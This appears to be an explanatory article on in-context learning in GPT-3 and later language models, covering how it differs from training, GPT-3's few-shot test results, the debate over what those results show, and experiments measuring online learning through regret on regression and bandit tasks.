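# In-context learning in GPT-3 and later language models, and whether training aimed at it

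## What is in-context learning, and how does it differ from training?

In-context learning is a change in a language model's predictions, usually an improvement, that comes from the text of its prompt while the numbers set by training stay as they were. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the effect its name when they presented GPT-3, a model built at the company OpenAI. A very small prompt is enough to illustrate it:

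```
France: Paris
Japan: Tokyo
Kenya: Nairobi
Peru:
```

A model like GPT-3 will very probably continue with "Lima", even though the four lines don't include an instruction to name a capital city. After "Peru:" alone, a recipe or a football result would also be a reasonable continuation, but the three pairs above make a capital much more likely. This happens without retraining the model, and the effect lasts only while the pairs are in the prompt.

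### Training on the next token

The model processes text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. GPT-3 splits text the same way as its predecessor, GPT-2, which used a list of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*).

At each position in a text the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. Multiply together the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came, and the result is the probability of the whole text. Training pushes that number up. In practice one works with logarithms and brings down a quantity called the loss, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

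$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms); if it gave a probability of 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. Every position counts equally in the loss, even though the model has much more context for predicting the last token of a long passage than the first.

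Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss, and the training program moves all the weights a little way in those directions:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then it takes a fresh batch of text and does the same again. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens in batches that soon grew to 3.2 million, which works out at something like a hundred thousand steps. This long first phase is pretraining. When it ends the weights normally stay fixed, and everything a user sees comes from a network that has stopped changing in this sense.

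### What does change when the model runs

Running the model once on a prompt is called a forward pass. Each token becomes a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3), the lists go through 96 layers of arithmetic, and the last layer gives the probabilities for the next token. To produce a longer answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Much of that arithmetic treats each position by itself. Attention is the part that lets one position draw on the earlier ones, so any influence of "France: Paris" on what follows "Peru:" has to pass through it. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a primer written for neuroscientists, set out the steps. From the numbers $x_t$ at position $t$ (now standing for the list of numbers, where the loss formula had the token itself), the layer computes a query, a key and a value:

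$$q_t = W^Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W^K x_t, \qquad v_t = W^V x_t.$$

It multiplies the current query against the key of every position so far, which gives each position a score, and converts the scores into shares $\alpha_{t,\tau}$ that add up to one. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,\tau} \, v_\tau.$$

The three matrices $W$ are weights, which stay the same for every prompt. The queries, keys, values and shares are activations, temporary numbers that the model computes from each prompt.

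The key and value for "Paris" don't change when later tokens arrive, because each position depends only on what comes before it. The software therefore stores them in what engineers call the KV cache, and each new token adds its own keys and values in every layer. GPT-3's dimensions imply about 2.4 million stored numbers per token, or nearly five billion for the longest text it can take in. The model has more than thirty times as many weights.

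The store grows with the length of the text, and the computation needed to compare every query with every key grows with the square of that length. As Irie and Gershman explain, designers therefore set a maximum length, called the context window, and the model cannot use any text outside it. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. By the mid-2020s, windows ranged from hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens. A longer window delays the point at which text drops out, but it does not move anything from the activations into the weights.

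### Fine-tuning and prompting

Suppose someone wants a model that reliably names a country's capital. Before GPT-3, the usual method was fine-tuning, which means collecting labelled examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and continuing gradient descent on them. This changes the model's weights, so afterwards the input "Peru:" gives "Lima" in every session, with no examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues list two drawbacks of fine-tuning. It needs a new dataset for every task, and the model may fit quirks of that dataset and then do badly on anything outside it.

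Prompting does not change the model's weights. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt holds only an instruction, such as "Name the capital of each country", followed by "Peru:". One-shot prompting adds one worked example, or demonstration. Few-shot prompting adds several, usually between 10 and 100 for GPT-3, because no more would fit in its context window. The prompt at the top of this section has three demonstrations and no instruction. In all these cases the model predicts what comes next, as it was trained to do.

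Several terms in this area are used inconsistently. "Few-shot learning" is an older machine learning term that, as Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, ordinarily means adapting a model's parameters (its weights) to a handful of examples. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. Some earlier writers also used "zero-shot" for any method without weight updates, even when the prompt was full of examples. Dong and colleagues define in-context learning by demonstrations, while Brown and colleagues also count instructions. The wider usage is more convenient because a definition or correction in the prompt can shift the model's predictions in the same way as a worked example.

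### Two loops

Brown and colleagues described pretraining and in-context learning as an outer and an inner loop. In the outer loop, pretraining, gradient descent changes the model's weights over many texts, and the model acquires a broad set of skills and an ability to recognize patterns. In the inner loop, the model uses those skills and that ability to adapt to a task within a single text. They called this inner loop "in-context learning", which "occurs within the forward-pass upon each sequence". The scheme comes from meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which a slow process trains a system to be good at a second, faster kind of learning.

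GPT-3 had surely seen Lima named as the capital of Peru many times in pretraining, so the three pairs in the capitals prompt only had to show which fact about Peru to give. If the prompt used an invented rule, the pairs would have to supply the rule as well. Brown and colleagues meant their terms, including "learning", to cover both cases and left open which of them GPT-3's results showed.

People use the word "online" for two kinds of learning. In one sense, a system learns online if it takes examples one at a time, predicts each answer before seeing it, and improves as it goes along. The capitals prompt has this form. The model computes a prediction after "Japan:" with one pair before it, after "Kenya:" with two, and after "Peru:" with three. In the other sense, a system learns online if its weights change during use, so that today's conversation affects tomorrow's model. GPT-3 learns online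 in the first sense at most. How steadily it improves from one example to the next is an empirical question, but the examples in a prompt don't change its weights. Updating the trained weights at every time step is possible in principle, though Irie and Gershman remark that such algorithms are uncommon in practice.

### Networks that learned with fixed weights before GPT-3

The idea that a network can learn without changing its weights was already decades old in 2020. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that a recurrent network (one that feeds its own state back to itself at each step) can approximate a learning algorithm with fixed weights. They concluded that a system may show learning behaviour without any change in its synapses. In *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) explained that the weights encode a learning algorithm,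 while signals circulating in the network hold what it has learned, much like short-term memory. Later descriptions of in-context learning use similar terms.

Somebody still had to design those networks. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, used gradient descent to find the learning procedure instead. They trained a recurrent network on sequences of examples, each sequence drawn from a different function. At every step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and it had to predict the answer to the new input. Because each answer arrived one step late, the network couldn't just copy it. Errors at every step added to the loss, so to achieve a low loss the network had to work out the function quickly from the examples so far.

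In the hardest of their experiments the functions were quadratics in two variables,

$$a x_1^2 + b x_2^2 + c x_1 x_2 + d x_1 + e x_2 + f,$$

with the six coefficients chosen at random and the results rescaled. The network had 5,373 weights and trained on 128 such functions. Once trained, it could approximate a quadratic function after about 35 examples. For functions of two true-or-false inputs, six examples were enough. The type of network mattered: on a set of 14 of those true-or-false functions, only the design known as long short-term memory succeeded, and two simpler recurrent designs failed. Hochreiter and colleagues called the procedures that came out of this "online learning algorithms", and they plainly had the first sense in mind. They also reset the network's state after each sequence, which wiped out what it had picked up about that function and left the ability to learn the next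 one.

A second line of work slightly blurs the distinction between weights and activations. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks in which one part, with slowly trained weights, rewrites the "fast weights" of another part as the input comes in. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) used fast weights as a third kind of memory, which changes more slowly than activations but much faster than ordinary weights. In one test, a network had to read a string like "c9k8j3f1" and then name the digit that had followed "c". With 20 recurrent units, their network got 1.8 per cent of these wrong, compared with about 60 per cent for a long short-term memory network of the same size. They also showed that their fast weights had the same effect as attention to past states, with each state counting in proportion to its similarity to the present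 one.

Irie and Gershman give the corresponding result for transformers, the attention-based type of network to which GPT-3 belongs. Drop the step that converts scores into shares, and the output of attention becomes $y_t = W_t q_t$, where the matrix $W_t$ starts at zero and grows by one term per token:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

In this simplified model, the stored keys and values are a temporary weight matrix computed from the prompt. The equivalence is not exact for GPT-3, which keeps the conversion step. Still, it is more precise to say that the trained weights, which persist after the text is processed, do not change than to say that no weights change.

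GPT-2 was GPT-3's immediate predecessor. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough language model would begin to infer and perform tasks demonstrated in its training text, because doing so would help it predict that text. They labelled their 2019 tests zero-shot, though some of the prompts contained examples. For translation, the prompt gave pairs of the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by an unfinished pair. The results were mostly poor. GPT-2 did slightly worse at translating English to French than word-by-word substitution from a bilingual word list, and it answered 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly. But adding "TL;DR:" after a news article made it produce something like a summary, and removing that cue lowered its score by 6.4 points. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues took the same basic approach, made the model more than a hundred times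 larger, and systematically varied the number of demonstrations.

### Why models of the GPT-3 era make the cleaner case

Hochreiter and colleagues arranged their data so that training rewarded learning from examples, but nobody arranged GPT-3's data for that purpose. It consisted mostly of web pages, with some books and Wikipedia, and the loss was the plain sum over tokens given above. Researchers writing for the Stanford AI Lab called in-context learning a mystery because the model "isn't trained to learn from examples", yet appears to do so.

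The puzzle is sharpest for GPT-3-era models, meaning the large models of roughly 2020 to 2023 that were trained mainly on next-token prediction. Many later models had further training that bears directly on it. Dong and colleagues describe several kinds. Some developers fine-tuned models on a broad range of tasks, with several demonstrations in each prompt. Others replaced natural labels such as "positive" with arbitrary symbols like "foo", so that the model had to work out what the labels meant from the examples. Google's FLAN was trained on instructions covering more than 60 datasets, and its successors used over a thousand tasks. FLAN itself dates from the 2020 to 2023 period, so "GPT-3-era" refers more to how a model was trained than to when.

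If a model with that history picks up a rule from its prompt, it is hard to tell whether it learned to do this from predicting ordinary text or from the later exercises designed to train that ability. GPT-3 had no such exercises, so they can't explain its ability. Ordinary text does contain some demonstrations, which complicates the first explanation a little. Radford and colleagues, for example, found French phrases with their English translations scattered through GPT-2's training pages. But people wrote those for other people, not to teach a network how to learn.

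## What did GPT-3 show it could pick up from a prompt?

From its prompt, GPT-3 could pick up the rule of a word puzzle, the meaning of an invented noun, or just the layout of an exam question. These are very different achievements, and most of the GPT-3 paper doesn't help much in telling them apart, because it consists largely of scores on standard benchmarks and the web is full of similar text. So Brown and colleagues also devised a few tests that they hoped were unlike anything in the training data.

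### Unscrambling words

One group of these tests used 10,000 common English words, each 5 to 14 letters long, garbled in five ways. GPT-3 had to recover the original word. In the few-shot setting, it first read 100 garbled words with their solutions. The table shows the percentage of words it recovered exactly.

| Task | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
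| Anagram, first two and last two letters in place | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, only first and last letters in place | criroptuon → corruption | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 |
| Reverse the letters | stcejbo → objects | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The zero-shot prompt was an instruction to unscramble the letters into a word, followed by the garbled word. This instruction was slightly wrong for the task with symbols inserted into the word, because the letters were already in order. One solved example made the task clear and raised the score from about 8 per cent to 45 per cent, and 100 examples raised it to 67 per cent.

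Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time". Their reasons were that it could rarely do the tasks without examples, and that the tasks are so artificial that the training text probably didn't contain them, although the researchers couldn't confirm this. The tasks are also harder for a language model than they look, because GPT-3 reads tokens, not letters, and a garbled word breaks up into quite different tokens from the original. To match them, the model needs some knowledge of which letters each token contains. No fixed procedure turns the anagrams or the rotated words back into the originals, so for those the model also has to search for a word that fits.

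But every answer was a common word, so GPT-3 didn't have to learn "succession", for example, from the prompt. Once it ignored the symbols, hardly any other word was possible. The examples showed how the garbled string related to the answer, while the vocabulary and spelling were already in the weights. A stricter test would have used nonsense strings as the answers, so that knowing English wouldn't help.

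GPT-3 reversed only 44 of the 10,000 words correctly, even with 100 examples in the prompt. Reversal is perhaps the easiest of the five rules to state, and 100 examples make it about as clear as it could be, so a model can be unable to do a task even when the prompt specifies it clearly.

For the inserted-symbols task, Brown and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of examples for models of different sizes, with and without a written description of the task. They called these plots in-context learning curves, and the curves are much steeper for the larger models. With no examples, one example and 100 examples, a model with 1.3 billion weights scored 0, 1.2 and 4.2 per cent. A model with 13 billion weights scored 0.9, 6.6 and 27.3 per cent, and the full GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 8.3, 45.4 and 67.2 per cent. Brown and colleagues concluded that larger models make better use of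 the information in their context. That is a natural reading, but larger models can also spell more words correctly. The steeper curves could mean that larger models infer the rule from fewer examples, or that they are better at applying a rule the smaller models had also inferred.

### Arithmetic

The arithmetic tests asked questions in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exactly correct answers. There were ten tests with 2,000 random problems each, and the few-shot prompts held 50 solved problems. For addition, the full GPT-3 got these percentages right:

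| Digits in each number | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Up to three | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Up to four | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Up to five | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |

GPT-3 probably did not answer three-digit arithmetic problems by recalling them from its training data. Brown and colleagues searched that data for the 2,000 test additions, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and found 17. A similar search found 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The searches would have missed problems in tables or in other wordings, but there are a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000, so wholesale memorisation was unlikely. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like failed calculations, often the result of not carrying the one.

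So GPT-3 was probably calculating, but it may not have learned to do so from the prompt. With no examples, it got three-quarters of the two-digit additions right, and that ability can only have come from its weights. Adding examples to the prompt made its answers more reliable.

### Invented words

Brown and colleagues also gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked for a sentence using each. A person wrote the first definition and sentence, about a small furry animal called a "whatpu". After that, a person wrote the definitions and GPT-3 wrote the sentences. To do a "farduddle" was to jump up and down really fast, and GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". A "Gigamuru" was a type of Japanese musical instrument, and GPT-3 wrote about a narrator who got one from an uncle and loved to play it at home. GPT-3 also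 put the verb "screeg", to swing a sword at something, into the past tense, but spelled it "screeghed", with an extra "h".

Brown and colleagues judged all five of these sentences correct or at least plausible, and they didn't retry or leave out any prompts. GPT-3 must have got the meaning of "Gigamuru" from the prompt, because the word had no meaning before. But the definition attached a new name to a familiar kind of thing. GPT-3's training data already included plenty of text about instruments, including text about people playing them at home and getting them from relatives.

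In another test, Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 write news articles. Given only the first sentence of a story, it often continued with replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. When they instead gave it three news articles, followed by the title and subtitle of a fourth, it reliably wrote the fourth. Readers asked to tell these articles from real ones were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Three articles are too few to teach a model to write news, so the prompt supplied little more than the genre.

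### New tasks and familiar ones

Brown and colleagues acknowledged this problem and described a spectrum from recognising a task seen in training to learning one from scratch. At the recognition end, the training data contained examples just like those in the prompt. In between, the model recognises a familiar task in a new format, or adapts a general skill like question answering to a particular style. They thought GPT-3's position might vary from task to task, and that it was most likely to be learning from scratch on tasks with scrambled or invented words. They said its ability to translate must have come from pretraining.

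The translation scores are useful here because they show how much a prompt can do when there is nothing for the model to learn except what is being asked. From Romanian to English, Brown and colleagues measured 19.9 points with no examples, 38.6 with one and 39.5 with 64, on a scale of 100 that reflects overlap with a human translation. One sentence pair almost doubled the score, and you can't learn Romanian from one sentence. GPT-3 already had the Romanian, and the example must have shown it what to do with it. (The layout changed as well, from a question to a sentence followed by an equals sign, which may account for part of the jump.)

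GPT-3 did much the same on words with inserted symbols, scoring poorly without examples and much better with one. This weakens one of the two reasons for thinking that it learned to unscramble words at test time, because a model can fail without examples and succeed with them even if it already had the skill. The argument then depends on the other reason, that the training text is unlikely to have contained such tasks. It's plausible that the text lacked the exact format, but less plausible that it lacked related material. Anagram puzzles are common online, and people put dots and stars between letters to get rude words past filters.

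Sometimes an example made GPT-3 less accurate. On LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2 per cent right with no examples, 72.5 with one and 86.4 with fifteen. When they gave examples, Brown and colleagues recast the test as filling in a blank, and they suggested that the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern. If so, GPT-3 was learning the question format from the extra examples and already had the language ability it needed to answer.

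### The fiftieth example

A few days after the GPT-3 paper came out, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) complained in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that the GPT-3 paper showed very little learning in progress. Nostalgebraist had used GPT-2 a great deal and thought highly of it. Nostalgebraist pointed out that the paper was full of graphs of performance against model size, but had only two of performance against the number of examples. One was the graph for inserted symbols, and the other was for SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding. The SuperGLUE graph was nearly flat after the first example.

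GPT-3 averaged 58.2 on SuperGLUE with no examples in the prompt, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32. The first example raised the average by 10.7 points, and the next 31 together raised it by another 4.3.

Even the first gain is less impressive than it looks. One of the eight tests asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored zero on it without examples, presumably because it never gave the answer in the expected form. With one example it scored 48.6, which is about chance. This change accounts for roughly 6 of the 10.7 points and doesn't reflect a better understanding of words. Mixed benchmarks are also not very well suited to studying gradual learning. Researchers later tested GPT-3 on numerical functions and repeated gambles, where each new example does add information.

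The arithmetic results bothered nostalgebraist for a different reason. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary addition from its training text, it shouldn't need the prompt to establish what a plus sign means, since its ability to add already assumes the usual meaning. If it instead had a general ability to work out formal systems, such as addition, from examples, then the examples would matter a lot. But that would be an astonishing thing to find in a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that Brown and colleagues meant to claim it. They more likely meant that training teaches the model how to add and the prompt signals when to do so. In that case, nostalgebraist couldn't see what the model would learn from the fiftieth sum that it hadn't learned from the forty-ninth.

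GPT-3 seems to have picked up almost nothing about two-digit addition from the prompt, since it scored 99.6 per cent with only one example. Three-digit addition is less clear. The score rose from 65.5 per cent with one example to 80.4 per cent with fifty, so the other 49 helped, though surely not by clarifying what "plus" meant. One speculative explanation is that a long run of correct sums makes the next one more likely to be correct, because such a page is more probably an answer key than a child's homework. The 13-billion-weight model's results count against the idea that the examples were teaching addition, since its score on two-digit addition fell from 73.0 per cent with one example to 55.5 per cent with fifty.

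Nostalgebraist's third complaint was that the paper neglected its most interesting result, GPT-3's use of invented words. The task resembles the wug test, which developmental linguists use to see whether children can handle unfamiliar words, and earlier language models had found such tasks difficult. Brown and colleagues measured scores across model sizes for about 40 other tasks, but for this one they printed only a handful of sentences. The criticism seems fair, since testing a few hundred definitions would have given a success rate and shown whether smaller models could do it too.

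In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it, including the view that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion. But nostalgebraist withdrew the remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper one could imagine in 2020, and admitted misreading OpenAI's intentions. The post had treated few-shot prompting as a way to show what the model knew, while OpenAI meant it as a practical way to use the model.

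### Learning to learn

The replies on the forum LessWrong were often unsympathetic. One commenter objected that half the graphs in the paper compare zero, one and several examples, so it was unfair to say that the paper ignored the number of examples. Another thought the jump in three-digit arithmetic proved that GPT-3 has a general ability to detect and continue patterns. The commenter argued that the weights don't change while GPT-3 reads the prompt, so the improvement must happen as it reads. That is right, but it doesn't establish a general ability, because the model could be improving by using a skill it already had, as the Romanian example shows.

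A better reply was that several abilities were almost absent in the 13-billion-weight model and strong in the full GPT-3. With 50 examples, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8.4 to 80.4 per cent. A commenter took such jumps as evidence that something more general had appeared. Nostalgebraist answered that the effect of scale varied greatly across tasks, and that on many of them few-shot performance did not clearly improve as models grew. Participants also argued about how far the scores reflected the prompts. One reported that someone had already closed half the gap on the word-meaning test by writing better prompts, with no fine-tuning.

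The writer Gwern (2020) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same results. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that GPT-2 had learned how to do common language tasks, while GPT-3 had learned how to follow directions and pick up new tasks from a few examples. The essay calls this learning to learn and compares GPT-3's attention to the "fast weights" of earlier research.

Gwern also suggested why pretraining might produce such an ability. A network that predicts text can lower its loss by memorising, and early in training that is the easiest way. But the web contains far too many sums to memorise, so at some point a procedure for addition takes up less of the network than a list of answers. Gwern applied the same reasoning to procedures themselves. Training text contains countless small procedures, many of them slight variations on each other. Learning each one separately eventually takes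 up too much of the network as well, and a general method for working out the procedure from the text at hand predicts better. On this account, GPT-2 was too small, or saw too little data, to learn such a method.

This would explain a lot if true, but the GPT-3 paper doesn't test it. A model that had learned a very large number of separate skills, and was good at picking the one a prompt calls for, could produce similar scores. Gwern conceded that the usual benchmarks largely miss the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and relied more on samples of GPT-3's writing, such as its jokes and programming tutorials. Gwern also thought that poor prompts and the way GPT-3 splits up numbers had lowered its scores, which is a fair point about the arithmetic. The two writers agreed that benchmark averages were a bad way to see what GPT-3 could do, but disagreed about what a better test would find.

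### Tasks that nobody would write down

In the discussion, Nostalgebraist suggested one such test, which was to compare real arithmetic with various "fake arithmetics" that give familiar symbols unfamiliar meanings. GPT-3 should manage both if it had a general ability to infer formal systems, but should fail at the fake kinds if it had only learned real addition. A commenter agreed that the test was worth doing and proposed using a made-up symbol to distinguish the new operation from ordinary arithmetic. The commenter didn't expect GPT-3 to reason above the level of a fifth grader, and another reply pointed out that many people would have trouble inferring a new operation from a few examples.

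Frieda Rong's (2021) Stanford AI Lab blog post, *Extrapolating to Unnatural Language Processing with GPT-3's In-context Learning*, describes similar tests that used dates and categories instead of sums. In one task, GPT-3 had to rewrite dates in a format that nobody uses, so that 2014-06-01 became !06!01!2014!. In another, the examples swapped the names of ordinary categories, labelling vegetables as "sport" and sports as "animal". GPT-3 could pick up both the odd format and the swapped labels from the examples in its prompt.

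The example with swapped labels is the more informative of the two. GPT-3's training text about onions would favour "vegetable", so a model that only recognised the task as categorisation would give that label and be wrong. To answer "sport", it has to follow the pairing in the prompt over the one from training. Models can't be assumed to do this, because researchers later found that random labels in the examples do surprisingly little harm on many tasks. Still, GPT-3 already had the groups and the three names from training, and only had to pick up from the prompt which name went with which group. On Brown and colleagues' spectrum, that is somewhere between recognising a familiar task and learning one from scratch.

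## Does the model keep improving as examples and feedback arrive?

A model that learns online should make smaller errors as it reads more examples. Researchers tested this using regret, a quantity from the theory of online learning, on tasks such as fitting a curve to numbers or finding which slot machine pays best.

### Regret

Regret is the total loss over a run of predictions minus the total loss of the best fixed rule, chosen in hindsight:

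$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\hat{y}_t, y_t) \;-\; \min_{f \in F} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f(x_t), y_t).$$

In round $t$ the learner gets an input $x_t$, makes a prediction $\hat{y}_t$, and then sees the correct answer $y_t$. The loss $\ell$ can be the size of the error, and $F$ is the set of rules included in the comparison.

Suppose the rules have the form "multiply by $k$" and the correct answer is three times the input, except for a mistake in round three.

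| Round | Input | Correct answer | Prediction | Error | Error of "multiply by 3" | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The learner first repeats the input, then tries "add four", then gets close to tripling. Its errors add up to 12. A multiplier of 3 has a total error of 1, the lowest of any multiplier, so the learner's regret is 11. Its average regret per round falls from 5 after two rounds to 2.2 after five. A program that repeated the input every time would have a regret of 30 after five rounds, and its regret would keep growing at about the same rate.

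If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the gap between the learner's average loss and that of the best rule stays constant. If regret grows more slowly, the gap shrinks towards zero. With square-root growth, for example, a hundred times as many rounds bring ten times the regret, so the average gap is a tenth of what it was. To show learning, the gap must start large and then shrink, because a program with the right rule built in has no regret from the start.

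### Lines and curves

In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) tested how well GPT-3 could predict points on a straight line. They used text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The prompt described a machine that turns an input into an output, then listed pairs such as "x = 52, y = -209". Each machine's outputs followed a line with a slope of about −2 and an intercept of about −100, plus a little noise. GPT-3 predicted five outputs per machine, with all the earlier pairs included in the prompt.

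GPT-3's error fell as it saw more pairs. On the first machine it matched or slightly beat Bayesian linear regression, a statistical method that starts with assumptions about the likely slope and intercept and revises them with each data point. That method assumes a line, while GPT-3 was not told that the functions were linear. But the regression was a weak baseline here, because it wrongly assumed at the start that the intercept was probably within a few units of zero. GPT-3 also started with a wrong bias, towards positive, increasing functions.

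Coda-Forno and colleagues then put five machines in one prompt, each with its own line. GPT-3 did better on the later machines than on the first. They called this meta-in-context learning, meaning that earlier sets of examples improve the model's ability to learn from later ones. To see what had changed, they collected GPT-3's predictions for a new machine before giving it any of that machine's outputs. After two machines, it predicted negative, decreasing functions, and after three, the intercept of its predictions had moved towards −100.

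In a repeat of the test with 42 real-world datasets, five to a prompt, GPT-3 again improved from one dataset to the next. Most of the gain was in its first guess for each dataset, because it had picked up the range in which the answers lay. That is useful, but it is more a matter of knowing what answers to expect than of learning better from examples. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with slightly larger errors.

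Five points per task are too few to show steady improvement. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve later models on longer lists, without further training. In one task, only one of three input numbers affected the output. After 50 examples, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14 and GPT-4 had 2.26, compared with 0.12 for ordinary linear regression. Gradient boosting and random forests, two standard machine learning methods that don't assume a linear relationship, had errors of 2.58 and 5.32 on their default settings.

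A model might recognise a textbook function, so Vacareanu and colleagues also made up new ones, including

$$y = x + 10\sin\!\left(\tfrac{5\pi x}{100}\right) + 10\cos\!\left(\tfrac{6\pi x}{100}\right).$$

On this function, eight of the ten best methods were language models. The models did poorly when the data came from randomly initialised neural networks, though they still generally beat simple guesses such as the average of the earlier outputs.

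For seven functions, Vacareanu and colleagues also kept a running total of the errors as examples arrived and checked which of three curves fit it best. The table shows how many functions had each kind of growth.

| Method | In proportion to examples | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 1 | 0 |
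| Ordinary linear regression | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Linear regression quickly learns the two functions that are lines, but no line fits the other five, so its error on those persists. The two strongest language models kept improving on both kinds, while the smallest mostly did not. This is good evidence of online learning in the first sense, with two reservations. Vacareanu and colleagues used total error as their regret, which compares the model with a rule that is never wrong. We also can't tell what happens later from the best of three curves over a short run, although GPT-4 kept improving when they raised the number of examples from 20 to 500.

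### Slot machines

In regression, the examples arrive whatever the model predicts. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, the learner sees only the payout of the machine it chose. The regret is then

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best machine and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the machine chosen in round $t$. To find the best machine, the learner has to explore, which means sometimes trying one that looks worse. According to a classic theorem that *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) restates, regret must grow at least logarithmically in the long run. An algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) achieves this rate by giving a bonus to options it has tried less often.

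Coda-Forno and colleagues had GPT-3 play two slot machines for ten rounds in each of five imaginary casinos. In the first casino it improved for four rounds, then levelled off, and did worse than a greedy policy that always picks the machine with the best average so far. After four casinos it matched the greedy policy and was only slightly behind the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. Its average estimate of a machine's payout also fell from 545 points before the first casino to 6.5 by the end, much closer to the true average of zero. But GPT-3 tended to avoid machines it knew little about, and ten rounds are too few for that habit to lower its score much.

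Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) ran longer games with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* One of five buttons paid out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, and the prompt held the history of the game. With the plainest prompt and 500 rounds, GPT-4 abandoned the best button early in more than 60 per cent of runs and never went back. Choosing a worse button lowers the expected payout by 0.2 per round, so failures at that rate add at least 0.12 per round to the average regret (the expected payout lost by not choosing the best button). Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which is a sign that the model has stopped learning.

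Only one set-up in these experiments led a model to explore well. It combined GPT-4 with a hint about exploring, a request to reason step by step, and a list of each button's average payout, calculated by a program. With this set-up, GPT-4 never chose the best button in the second half of the game in 3 per cent of 200-round games. When the raw history replaced the averages, the figure rose to 12 per cent, so some of the difficulty was in summarising past results. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models also often settled early on a poor option unless the prompt told them to explore.

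Some newer models do better, at least on easy problems. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, used three options with fixed payouts and gave the model the averages so far. When the options had meaningless names like "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had about the same regret as UCB, roughly 0.15 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Austin and colleagues then named the options "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" and gave the name "Highest" to the worst one. Qwen3's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story in the prompt. A third model, OLMo 3.1, reached 1.00 in one story, which means it took the worst option every time. When the names were accurate, Qwen3 had almost no regret, because it went straight to "Highest" without learning anything. Gemini was harder to mislead, but its regret reached 0.56 in a clothing task where ordinary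 knowledge pointed to the wrong item. Each condition had only ten runs, but the differences are very large.

### Rewards and corrections

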